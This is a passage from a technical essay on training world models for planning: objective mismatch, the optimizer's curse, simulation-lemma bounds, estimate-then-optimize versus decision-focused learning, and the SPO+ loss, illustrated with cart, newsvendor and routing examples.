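# Training world models to be accurate for the decisions made with them

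## World models, optimizers and the gap between prediction loss and planning results

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. Engineers train the model on recorded experience. A program then uses it to predict the outcomes of many possible actions, compares them and carries out the action that looks best. This approach appeals to people who build robots and industrial controllers largely because testing actions inside a model is inexpensive and doesn't damage equipment. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act from rewards, such methods are called "model-based".

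How to train a world model for planning is not fully settled. The model is usually trained to be accurate on average over the recorded data. But the quality of a plan depends on the model's accuracy at the handful of actions that look best, and the data may include few or none of them. A model can therefore predict very well on average and still lead to bad choices.

### A cart on a bend

An invented example introduces most of the vocabulary. A delivery cart has to round a bend in a warehouse at a speed *u* of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It earns a reward of *u* for the time saved. If it keeps its load through the bend, it earns another 10 at the dock one step later; if it spills the load, it earns nothing more. The true chance of a spill is zero at speeds 1 and 2, 10% at speed 3, 40% at speed 4 and 90% at speed 5.

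A policy is a rule that gives an action, or odds over actions, for each state: "always take the bend at speed 2" is one. A value function gives, for each state, the total future reward expected under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, here by a factor of 0.9 per step. Leaving the bend with the load intact has a value of 10, and a spill has a value of 0. The Bellman update re-estimates a state's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For a bend taken at speed *u*, with spill probability *p(u)*, it gives

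$$Q(u) = u + 0.9\,[(1-p(u))\cdot 10 + p(u)\cdot 0] = u + 9\,(1-p(u)).$$

Speed 3 comes out best, at 11.1.

The engineers do not know *p(u)* and have to learn it from a log of 1,000 passes by a cautious driver. The driver's habits are the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the training data. The driver took the bend 500 times at speed 1, 480 times at speed 2, 20 times at speed 3 and never faster. Two loads fell off, both at speed 3. Suppose the engineers model the risk as rising linearly from zero at speed 1, so that the predicted risk is *k*(*u* − 1), and fit the slope *k* to the data.

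The standard way to choose *k* is likelihood training, which fits the model to give the observed outcomes high probability. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim \mathcal D}\,[\log \hat M(s'\mid s,a)],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the data, $\hat M$ the model, and *s*, *a* and *s′* the state, the action and the next state. (If the outcome is a number with Gaussian noise of fixed size, this amounts to least squares.) For the cart it gives a slope of about 0.004.

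| Speed | Passes in the log | True spill risk | Predicted spill risk | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 480 | 0% | 0.4% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10% | 0.8% | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 1.2% | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 1.5% | 5.9 | 13.9 |

An optimizer is the planner, solver or learning policy that searches the model for the best choice. Here it compares the five numbers in the last column and picks speed 5. The model predicted a result of 13.9 at that speed, but the true expected result is 5.9. Regret is how much worse the chosen decision is, in reality, than the best available one, which here is 11.1 − 5.9 = 5.2. Yet over the logged passes the predicted risk is off by less than 0.4 percentage points on average. Testing the model on more passes by the same driver would again show a small average error.

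The error comes partly from the log, which has no record of speeds 4 and 5. The model is also misspecified, meaning that the class of models the engineers chose does not contain the true system, because no slope reproduces the true risks. Even with unlimited data covering all five speeds equally, likelihood training would give a slope of about 0.16, and the cart would run at speed 1, for a regret of 1.1. This regret would remain because the predicted value is a straight line in *u*, so the predicted best speed is always at one end of the range, while the true best speed is in the middle.

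A slope of 0.2 fits the cautious log badly, since it predicts a spill on one in five passes at speed 2, but none of the 480 passes at that speed had one. Yet planning with this slope sends the cart round at speed 1, which is a far better decision than the one reached with the slope that fits the log best.

### Why a low average does not protect the planner

Likelihood training weights each error by how often the situation occurs in the data. Speed 5 never occurs in the cart's log, so an error there has zero weight, however large it is. The optimizer compares every option it can reach without these weights and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

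The predicted value of an option is its true value plus an error, so picking the option with the highest prediction favours upward errors as much as it favours true value. When several candidates are about equally good, the error alone determines the choice. Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates its size. If *L* nearly tied candidates have independent Gaussian errors of scale σ, the amount by which the model overrates the winner grows like σ√(2 log *L*). Searching over 1,000 such candidates instead of 10 raises the factor multiplying σ from about 2.1 to 3.7, even if the model and its average error stay the same.

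Near-ties are the mild case because the optimizer still chooses among options of ordinary quality. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a search lowers its predicted cost while moving away from the actions in the training data, and so accumulates the errors that are rare in that data. Model exploitation means that an optimizer chooses an option because the model wrongly rates it highly.

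Keeping the search close to the data makes it harder to improve on the driver who made the log, because better choices tend to lie where the driver did not go. Recent refinements of the simulation lemma, the classical bound on how much performance can be lost to model error, therefore include a term for the distance between the new policy and the old one. Errors also grow with the length of the plan. To look twenty steps ahead, a planner feeds the model's own predictions back into it, and small one-step errors compound into large ones, as Wei and colleagues note.

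Some errors do no harm. If a model underrates every option by the same amount, for example, the ranking doesn't change, so the planner makes the same choice. Average error is therefore a poor guide to planning results, because it gives little weight to rare errors that ruin a plan and full weight to common errors that don't affect the choice.

### How the mismatch got its name

*Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) describes how control engineers began around 1990 to treat fitting a simplified model and designing the controller as one problem, because an exact model suits every purpose but the value of an approximate one depends on its use. In *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* (2013), Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues argued that when the model class is misspecified, even unlimited data and computation do not guarantee that the model with the smallest prediction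 error gives the best policy. They therefore searched for the model whose policy earned the highest reward.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between a model's training loss and the results of planning with that model. Lambert and colleagues used two standard simulated tasks, cartpole (balance a pole on a moving cart) and half cheetah (make a flat, two-legged figure run). Their method was PETS, which fits neural networks by likelihood and plans with the cross-entropy method. That planner samples a batch of random action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, samples new ones around them, and repeats.

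They gathered 1,000 trained models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, used each one to control its task, and averaged the reward over ten trials. They then correlated that reward with the likelihood the model assigned to three kinds of data: expert runs, data that PETS had collected while learning the task, and data spread over the whole range of states and actions. If accuracy determined performance, the correlations would be close to 1.

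| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Collected while learning the task | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Spread over the whole range | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In the cartpole column, as the argument above implies, reward correlates with accuracy along the path of a good controller but not with accuracy everywhere. Half cheetah does not follow the same order. Its expert figure comes from a plot with two separate clusters, which Lambert and colleagues trace to early trials that failed and could not recover. The numbers support a loose and variable link between likelihood and control. The correlation also depends on how likelihood is measured. When Lambert and colleagues scored half cheetah models on whole trajectories instead of small shuffled batches, it rose from just under 0.5 to 0.63, although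 larger batches alone raised it to 0.54.

On cartpole, reward also peaked at a quite different point in training from the one where validation loss was lowest, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have missed the one that earned the most reward. The loss was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data, but by then the reward earned by controllers built on the better networks had already peaked.

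In their most striking experiment, they attacked a trained cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 (the maximum is about 180). A search procedure adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a heavy penalty if the likelihood on validation data fell. It found a model with a reward of 98 and a slightly higher likelihood. This proves that a model can have a good likelihood and still lead to bad control, even when it is very close to a model that works. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search deliberately lowered the reward and ordinary training does not.

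As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues changed the weights in the loss. They sampled 25 million transitions across cartpole's states and actions, measured the distance *d* of each from the nearest of 200 points on an expert run, and multiplied its loss by a weight proportional to e^(−*d*), so that errors near the expert path counted most. Across training sets of 10 to 2,500 points, the re-weighted models learned the task from less data, but with the larger sets the results varied more from trial to trial. Performance also dropped when the training points lay too close to the expert path, because the controller is noisy and the model was no use once the cart strayed. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that the method needs the optimal path in advance, which is usually what one is looking for. They also considered weighting by reward, which needs no expert, but expected it to neglect the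 early part of the route to the reward.

### The gap in current models

These results came from small networks and states that the program could read directly. Many 2026 planners start from camera images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a predictor computes how an action changes that list. The planner, often still the cross-entropy method, searches for the action sequence whose predicted latent state is closest to that of a goal image.

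Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training a released model on PushT, a task in which a pusher moves a block into position. The first pass through the data cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. After that, the error kept falling in all three training runs, but planning success stayed about the same. Across the fifteen checkpoints from the first pass onwards, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On TwoRoom, where an agent must get through a doorway, a 93% cut in error changed success by −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to +3.1. Each evaluation used only 50 test episodes and could not resolve differences below roughly 4 to 7 points. A cautious reading is that greater accuracy helps while a model is still poor, but that beyond some point any further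 benefit is too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

Lu and colleagues examined why more accurate predictions don't always lead to better choices. They froze the last set of candidates a planner had considered, executed them all in the simulator, and had different versions of a model choose among them. Further training lowered prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but significantly improved the choice in only 7. Much of the error was common to all candidates in a given state, so removing it did not change their ranking. Reductions in the part of the error that can reorder candidates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for reductions in plain prediction error. The latter correlation is still substantial, and is fair evidence for those who defend training accurate models.

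Running the optimizer longer can produce worse plans even as their predicted cost falls. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the plan that the cross-entropy method held after each round of search. On Wall, another doorway task, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while predicted cost kept falling. The search had replaced working plans with failing ones that had lower predicted costs. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, this share was at most 8%. Part of the problem on Wall came from training data in which position labels disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82% success, and a penalty on suspicious plans raised the uncorrected model's success to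 76%.

A planner's success rate can hide poor choices among candidate plans. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran a small search on a maze task. The final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-rated candidate succeeded in 56.2%. The same planner still reached its goal in 89.6% of episodes when it could stop, observe and replan, because replanning corrects many bad choices before they matter. To test whether prediction errors caused the poor choices, Zhang and Li scored the actual outcomes instead of the predicted ones. This removed nearly all the regret in the maze but almost none on Push-T, so even a perfect predictor would have helped little on Push-T. The weak point there was the score itself, which measured distance to the goal image.

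In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vesessook and Yang describe an easily overlooked fault in how plans are scored. A planner typically looks *H* steps ahead, executes only the first *K* of them and then plans again. The usual score judges a plan by its predicted state at step *H*, which the controller never reaches under that plan. A model may therefore look bad only because its plans are scored at the wrong step. With the model unchanged, scoring plans at the end of the executed part restored planning on PushT and TwoRoom, and summing the score along the whole trajectory fixed much of a broader set of standard tasks.

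The harder case was a deceptive version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where an agent that heads straight for the goal gets stuck. The best success rate using latent distance or value was 26.5%. Success rose to between 78.8% and 92.7% when the planner used intermediate waypoints and a local controller to reach them. Retrieving the nearest recorded example was also a strong competitor, so the waypoints may not explain all of the improvement. Bad planning is therefore not enough reason to blame the prediction loss. The learned representation here was already usable, and a new training loss would have addressed the wrong problem.

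The mismatch has reappeared in models that generate video. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers who rank these models by image quality are repeating the old mistake with new metrics, mostly without referring to the earlier work.

### Four views and three disputes

Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Some would make the model more accurate but keep likelihood training. For the cart, they would give the model a separate risk for each speed and record some fast passes. They argue that an accurate model of the world is useful for every task, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.

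Others want to train the model on how much its errors worsen decisions. They pass its prediction to the optimizer, measure the regret of the resulting decision (how much worse it is than the best possible one), and adjust the model to reduce that regret. By this measure, a slope of 0.2 is better than a slope of 0.004, regardless of what is in the log. Any training that weights a model's errors by their effect on decisions is called decision-aware training. For one-shot problems, where a prediction goes straight to an optimization solver, it is usually called decision-focused learning.

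A third approach trains the model only to reproduce values. A value-equivalent model gives the same Bellman updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions. It need not predict where the parcels roll after a spill, because that doesn't change any value. This approach was the most common among the 46 papers that Wei and colleagues surveyed.

Another option is to keep the loss and change the data or restrain the optimizer. If the cart is limited to speeds that appear in the log, planning with the flawed straight-line model gives speed 3, which happens to be the right choice. The same rule would have led to a regret of 0.1 if the driver had never gone above speed 2.

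These camps disagree about whether decision-aware training still helps when the model is large enough. If the model has a separate risk for every speed and plenty of passes at each, likelihood training alone is enough to get the cart's speed right, but how close real systems come to that condition is an open question. The camps also disagree about whether decision-aware training only moves the error to what the loss leaves out. The slope of 0.2 gives a decent speed, but an insurer couldn't use it to estimate how many parcels break. Finally, they disagree about what such a model can guarantee to a planner, or to a safety check that has to rule out a spill, when its predicted risks are no longer meant to be the true ones.

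## The case for fitting the world accurately first

A planner that searches a perfect world model finds the best available policy, whatever the rewards are. Real models are imperfect, so the case for likelihood training depends on how quickly plans get worse as the model becomes less accurate, and on whether fitting the same model to the same data in another way would give better decisions.

### The simulation lemma

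The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, bounds how far a model can misjudge a policy. Take a model with the correct rewards, all between 0 and 1, and let δ be its largest error in predicting the next state, over all states and actions. The error here is total variation distance, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes. With a discount factor of γ (0.9 in the cart example), every policy π and state *s* satisfy

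$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where *V* is the true value and $\hat V$ the model's.

The bound comes from adding up discounted errors over time. After *t* steps, the model has misplaced at most *t*δ of the probability, so its expected reward for that step is off by at most *t*δ. But *t*δ grows without limit. With δ = 0.01, the sum treats 200% of the probability as misplaced after 200 steps, which is impossible.

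Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this overcounting. They tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − δ per step. After *t* steps the misplaced probability is therefore at most 1 − (1 − δ)^*t*, and the sum becomes

$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

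For a model with δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Original bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, where rewards a hundred steps away still matter, the original bound is almost as large as the largest possible value, so it rules out almost nothing. The tight bound is half as large, and Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a machine actually earns 1 at every step forever, but in the model it has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, after which it earns nothing. Its true value is 100, but its predicted value is 50.3.

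An optimizer can lose twice this amount, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one the optimizer picks. Guaranteeing regret below 2 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 requires a δ of about 0.0001. Few learned models of anything complicated are likely to be that accurate everywhere. The machine is a worst case, however, since it loses all later reward after one wrong prediction. Errors that confuse states of similar value do much less damage.

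The lemma is a good argument for having an accurate model because it holds for every policy, including the one the optimizer ends up with, and because δ does not depend on the rewards. It is a weaker argument for expecting likelihood training to produce such a model, because δ is a maximum error and likelihood training controls an average. By Pinsker's inequality, if a model's average log-likelihood falls short of the truth's by ε, its total variation error averages at most √(ε/2) over the data. The maximum can still be large. The cart's model, for example, was close to the truth on the logged data but off by 88 percentage points at speed 5.

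### Fitting the model or fitting the decision

Statisticians have directly compared the two ways of fitting, mostly on one-shot decisions, where errors have no time to build up. A standard test case is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must order stock before it knows the demand. Suppose the shop pays 1 for each unit left over and 5 for each unit it runs short. The order with the lowest average cost then covers demand with probability 5/6. If demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that order is 0.97 above the mean.

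Estimate-then-optimize fits the demand distribution by maximum likelihood and then computes the best order for it. Here that means averaging past demand and adding 0.97. Integrated estimation-optimization, a form of decision-focused learning, instead picks the parameters whose resulting order would have cost the least on the past data. With one product, that means ordering enough to have covered demand on five sixths of past days.

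If demand is normal with that standard deviation, both orders approach the best one as data accumulate, but the integrated order has about 2.2 times the variance of the estimate-then-optimize order. Near the best order, the extra cost grows with the square of the error, so expected regret is also about 2.2 times as high. With 50 observations, it is roughly 2.2% of the lowest achievable cost for the integrated order and 1.0% for estimate-then-optimize.

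Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that the same ranking holds for a broad class of smooth, nonlinear costs when the model class contains the truth. In large samples, the chance that regret exceeds any given threshold is no higher with estimate-then-optimize than with the integrated approach. Sample average approximation, which uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the data, does no better than either.

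The reason is that near the optimum the regret of a fitted parameter θ̂ is approximately

$$R(\hat\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0),$$

where θ₀ is the true parameter and *H* measures how sharply the expected cost curves around it. Both approaches share the same *H*, so the one with less noise in θ̂ has less regret. The Cramér-Rao bound sets a floor on the variance of well-behaved estimators, and maximum likelihood reaches that floor in large samples. The integrated approach uses the data only through their effect on costs, and in doing so it discards information about θ.

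When the model is misspecified, the ranking reverses. If the shop's model assumes a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, estimate-then-optimize orders 1.93 above the mean and pays about 33% more than necessary, however much data it collects. The integrated approach lowers its estimate of mean demand until the order is right. In general, it converges to the best decision that any parameters in the class can produce, while estimate-then-optimize converges to the decision that is optimal for the most likely parameters, which can be no better and is often worse.

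Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated a shop with five products and samples of 10 to 50 observations, repeating each setting 50 times. Estimate-then-optimize had the lowest regret when the model assumed the right standard deviations and the highest when it assumed wrong ones. The same reversal appeared with a limit on total stock, with demand that depended on observed features, and in a portfolio problem. When they moved the assumed standard deviations away from the true values in stages, the ranking changed gradually. When the assumed values were far from the true ones, more data stopped reducing the regret of either model-based approach.

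These were very small models. The version of the theorem without observed features requires that the model have no more parameters than there are decision variables, which excludes most neural networks.

### Slightly wrong models

With unlimited data, any error in the model is enough to make the integrated approach better than estimate-then-optimize. With a finite sample, a small error can do less harm than the integrated approach's extra noise. Estimate-then-optimize stays ahead up to about 130 observations if the shop's assumed standard deviation is 10% too high, and up to about 13,000 if it is 1% too high.

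*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the size of the misspecification with sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√*n* for *n* observations. Estimate-then-optimize has the lowest regret when the misspecification is much smaller than the noise, and the highest when it is much larger. When the two are of similar size, expected regret has a variance part, which is lowest for estimate-then-optimize, and a bias part, which is highest for it. The integrated approach falls in between on both. It had the lowest regret in the paper's newsvendor simulations of this case, but these covered only two kinds of misspecification, and the theory does not show that any one method is best in general.

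Misspecification hardly affects decisions when a small change in the model's parameters can imitate the difference between the model and the truth, because likelihood training makes that change. Lan and colleagues give the example of a normal distribution tilted so that it is no longer normal. To a first approximation, the tilt is a shift in the mean, so training moves the fitted mean and the decision stays close to the best one.

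*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that where the flaw does matter, the integrated approach's regret settles at a lower level and gets there faster. The integrated approach targets the parameters that minimize the true cost within the model class. Small estimation errors around that minimum have only a second-order effect, so the remaining regret shrinks like 1/*n*. Estimate-then-optimize targets the most likely parameters, which generally don't minimize the true cost, so the same errors have a first-order effect and regret fluctuates by about 1/√*n*. Even so, the paper's finite-sample analysis shows that estimate-then-optimize can make very large regrets rarer when the model is nearly correct.

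For a fixed model class, collecting more data weakens the case for likelihood training. Its defenders can answer that engineers with more data should also use a richer model. That works if the data grow fast enough to estimate the extra parameters accurately. Elmachtoub and colleagues caution that a correct model with many parameters may be so noisy that a small, wrong one gives better decisions.

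### Faster learning when near-ties are rare

The advantage of likelihood training can be much larger in linear problems. For example, a planner might choose a route when the travel time on each road depends on the weather and recent traffic. A route's travel time is the sum of its road times, so the planner needs only the expected time on each road, which ordinary least squares can estimate. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compared this plug-in approach with an integrated one that picks the predictor whose routes would have been fastest on the data.

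Without further conditions, their bounds on the regret of both approaches shrink like 1/√*n*. The difference appears once near-ties are rare. Let Δ(*x*) be the gap in expected cost between the best option and the next best in situation *x*. The condition is that for some constants *C* and α,

$$\Pr\big(0<\Delta(X)\le g\big)\le (C g)^{\alpha}\quad\text{for every } g>0.$$

A larger α means that near-ties are rarer. With α = 0 the condition excludes nothing, while α = 1 is typical when the features vary continuously and costs depend on them smoothly. If the class of predictors contains the truth, then up to logarithmic factors the regret bounds are

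$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}\ \text{(plug-in)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}\ \text{(integrated)}.$$

With α = 1 these are 1/*n* and 1/*n*^(2/3). Cutting regret by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as much data in the first case and 1,000 times as much in the second.

The plug-in rate follows from a short argument. With *n* observations, the prediction error is about 1/√*n*. An error of that size changes the choice only where the gap is smaller still, which happens with a probability of about (1/√*n*)^α. The loss is then also about 1/√*n*, and multiplying the two gives the rate. (The proof needs accurate predictions in almost every situation, so Hu and colleagues add an assumption that a small average error implies small errors nearly everywhere.)

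Their simplest example shows why the integrated approach is slower. A feature *X* is uniform between −1 and 1, the unit cost is *X* plus noise, and the decision is a number between −1 and 1. The best decision is 1 when *X* is negative and −1 when it is positive. The model has to learn the threshold θ at which the best decision switches. The true threshold is 0, and using θ instead gives a regret of θ²/2. Least squares estimates the threshold from *n* samples with an error of about 1/√*n*, so its regret is about 1/*n*.

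The integrated approach compares thresholds only by the losses from the decisions they lead to. Moving the threshold from 0 to θ changes the decision only for observations between the two, so the noise in the comparison is about √(θ/*n*), while the true difference is about θ². The difference exceeds the noise only when θ is larger than about *n*^(−1/3), which leaves a regret of about *n*^(−2/3). In simulations with 500 repetitions at each sample size, regret fell as *n*^(−1.02) for the plug-in approach and *n*^(−0.669) for the integrated one.

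The faster rate depends on the class of predictors containing the true one. Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the integrated rate by assuming only that the best policy lies in a given class. The integrated approach keeps more of its guarantee when the class is misspecified. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) extends that approach's fast rates to misspecified classes, with an allowance for the gap between the best policy in the class and the best overall.

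Hu and colleagues compared least squares with integrated training on a 5 × 5 road grid, and the better method depended on the model. Travel times on the 40 roads were fifth-degree polynomials of five features, and samples ranged from 50 to 1,000 observations. Exact integrated training was too hard to compute, so they used SPO+, a standard convex substitute. With the correct polynomial terms, least squares led to better routes. With a plain linear model, SPO+ did better, although its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel model, which could approximate the true travel times closely, least squares beat SPO+ and came close to its own results with the correct terms.

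This last comparison is the most encouraging for likelihood training, because engineers can choose a flexible model without knowing the true equations. But it covers only one simulated problem, and it uses SPO+ as a substitute for the exact integrated objective, which may explain some of SPO+'s disadvantage.

### Reusing the model

An accurate model remains useful when the task changes. If the cart's loads become five times as valuable, the best speed falls from 3 to 2. A planner that uses the true spill risks can calculate the new speed without new data or training.

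A model fitted for one decision may not work well for another. In the shop that assumed a standard deviation of 2, the integrated approach reached the right order by estimating mean demand 0.97 too low. Suppose the cost of a leftover unit then rises from 1 to 5, the same as the cost of running short. The best order is now the mean. The likelihood model gives that order despite its wrong standard deviation, but the integrated model's order is 0.97 too low, which costs the shop about 43% more than necessary. The shop could refit the model on its stored demand data, but it would have to do so after every change.

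Hu and colleagues also stress that interpretable predictions are useful in tools that support a human decision-maker. A dispatcher can understand a predicted travel time by itself, and so can question it or ask what would happen if a road closed. The plug-in approach also works with any regression method, whereas the integrated objective is nonconvex and often hard to optimize.

### What the case assumes

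The statistical theorems apply to one-shot decisions made by an optimizer that finds the best, or very nearly the best, choice under the model. They do not cover planning many steps ahead, where the simulation lemma applies but gives much looser bounds.

They also assume that the data show how every possible decision would have turned out. The shop's data do, since a day's demand shows the cost of any order the shop might have placed. The cart's log shows only what happened at the speed the driver chose. If the model has a separate risk for each speed and the log has 200 passes at each of the five speeds, likelihood training would lead to speed 3 about 73% of the time and to speed 2 otherwise, for an expected regret of about 0.03. But every possible risk at speeds 4 and 5 fits the cautious driver's log equally well.

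Switching to an integrated loss does not fill this gap. When the data include only the cost of the decision taken, the 2024 analysis by Hu and colleagues requires past decisions to have varied in every direction that the available options span. Without that variation, it may be impossible to estimate what some policies would cost, so an integrated method could not reliably compare them either.

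## The case for training on the cost of wrong decisions

A model that is too simple for the system it describes must be wrong somewhere. Supporters of decision-focused learning prefer errors that don't change the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed one of the most widely used methods in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017), and they describe it as making "better" wrong predictions.

Like the theorems in the last section, the method needs data on how every option would have turned out, such as travel times on every road in a network.

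### The regret loss

Let *w* be a decision from a set *S* of allowed ones, with cost *c*ᵀ*w*. For a route, *w* has one entry per road, which is 1 if the route uses that road and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* lists the travel times. The model predicts the times ĉ from features such as the weather. A solver then finds *w*\*(ĉ), the route with the lowest predicted total. The loss is the regret of that route:

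$$\ell(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

This loss depends on the predicted times only through the route chosen, so doubling every predicted time doesn't change it. If a model predicted zero for every road, all routes would tie, and the model would get a perfect score if the solver happened to pick the best one. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by scoring the model on the worst of the tied decisions.

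Suppose Route A takes 10 minutes and Route B takes 11. One model predicts 11.2 minutes for A and 10.9 for B. Its mean squared error is only 0.725, but a driver who relies on it takes Route B, for a regret of 1 minute. Another model predicts 5 minutes for A and 16 for B. Its mean squared error is 25, yet a driver who relies on it takes Route A and has no regret. That model's prediction for Route A is still 5 minutes too short. A regret loss doesn't penalize this error, so anyone who needs the arrival time as well as the route has to get it from somewhere else.

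Elmachtoub and Grigas show a similar contrast with 20 observations of two roads whose costs depend nonlinearly on one feature. They fit a straight line to each road's costs. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the planner picks the wrong road over a range of feature values. The lines with the lowest regret look nothing like the data, but they cross almost in the right place, and the planner picks the right road for all 20 observations. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest that combining the two losses could make the lines look more like the data.

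### Why gradient descent fails on regret

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the prediction (11.2, 10.9) changes to (11.19, 10.9), the driver still takes Route B and the regret is still 1. The gradient of the regret is zero, so a training step changes nothing even though the decision is wrong.

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, locate the problem with the chain rule. If θ stands for the model's parameters, then

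$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\frac{d\ell}{dw^*}\,\frac{dw^*}{d\hat c}\,\frac{d\hat c}{d\theta}.$$

The outer two factors are easy to compute. The middle one measures how the solver's decision changes with the predictions. A linear problem always has a best solution at one of the finitely many corners of the allowed set. As the predictions change, the solution stays at one corner until it jumps to another. The middle factor is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

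### SPO+, a convex substitute

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the regret with an upper bound that has useful slopes. Write *z*\*(*c*) for the lowest cost achievable when the costs are *c*. Every decision that is optimal under ĉ has the same predicted cost, *z*\*(ĉ). For any number α, one can therefore subtract αĉᵀ*w* from the regret and add α*z*\*(ĉ) without changing it. Letting *w* range over all allowed decisions, instead of only those that are optimal under ĉ, can only raise the result:

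$$\ell(\hat c,c)\;\le\;\max_{w\in S}\{c^\top w-\alpha\,\hat c^\top w\}+\alpha\,z^*(\hat c)-z^*(c).$$

In a linear problem this bound equals the regret once α is large enough. Elmachtoub and Grigas fix α at 2, which may loosen it. They then replace *z*\*(ĉ) with ĉᵀ*w*\*(*c*), the predicted cost of the truly best decision, which cannot be lower. This gives the SPO+ loss:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in S}\{(c-2\hat c)^\top w\}+2\,\hat c^\top w^*(c)-z^*(c).$$

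As a function of ĉ, it is a maximum of linear functions plus a linear term, and so it is convex. If the model is linear too, training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The loss has kinks, where it has no ordinary gradient, but a subgradient serves the same purpose:

$$2\,\big(w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\big).$$

The best decision *w*\*(*c*) doesn't change during training, so each step needs only one solver call per example, with 2ĉ − *c* as the costs. The solver can be any program that returns a best decision.

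When there are two routes and Route A is better, the formula reduces to max(0, true gap − 2 × predicted gap), where the gap is the cost of B minus the cost of A. The prediction (11.2, 10.9) has a gap of −0.3, which gives a loss of 1.6 and a subgradient of (2, −2). Gradient descent therefore lowers the prediction for A and raises the one for B. With a step size of 0.1, the loss reaches zero in two steps.

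| Predicted costs of A and B | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11.2, 10.9) | 0.725 | B | 1 | 1.6 |
| (11.0, 11.1), after one step | 0.505 | A | 0 | 0.8 |
| (10.8, 11.3), after two steps | 0.365 | A | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 16) | 25 | A | 0 | 0 |

After one step the choice is right, but the loss stays positive until the predicted gap reaches half the true gap. This leaves a margin, so a small later error doesn't reverse the choice. The loss is zero for the prediction (5, 16), whose gap is more than half the true gap, so training doesn't correct it.

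Elmachtoub and Grigas also show that SPO+ generalizes the hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines. When the decision is yes or no and only its correctness counts, regret is the share of wrong answers and SPO+ is the hinge loss.

### When lower SPO+ means lower regret

Minimizing an upper bound on regret does not always minimize the regret itself. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it does, given unlimited data and a model that can make any prediction, if the costs in a given situation satisfy three conditions. Their distribution has positive density everywhere, it is symmetric about its mean $\bar c$, and the mean costs have a single best decision. The proof sets the average subgradient to zero:

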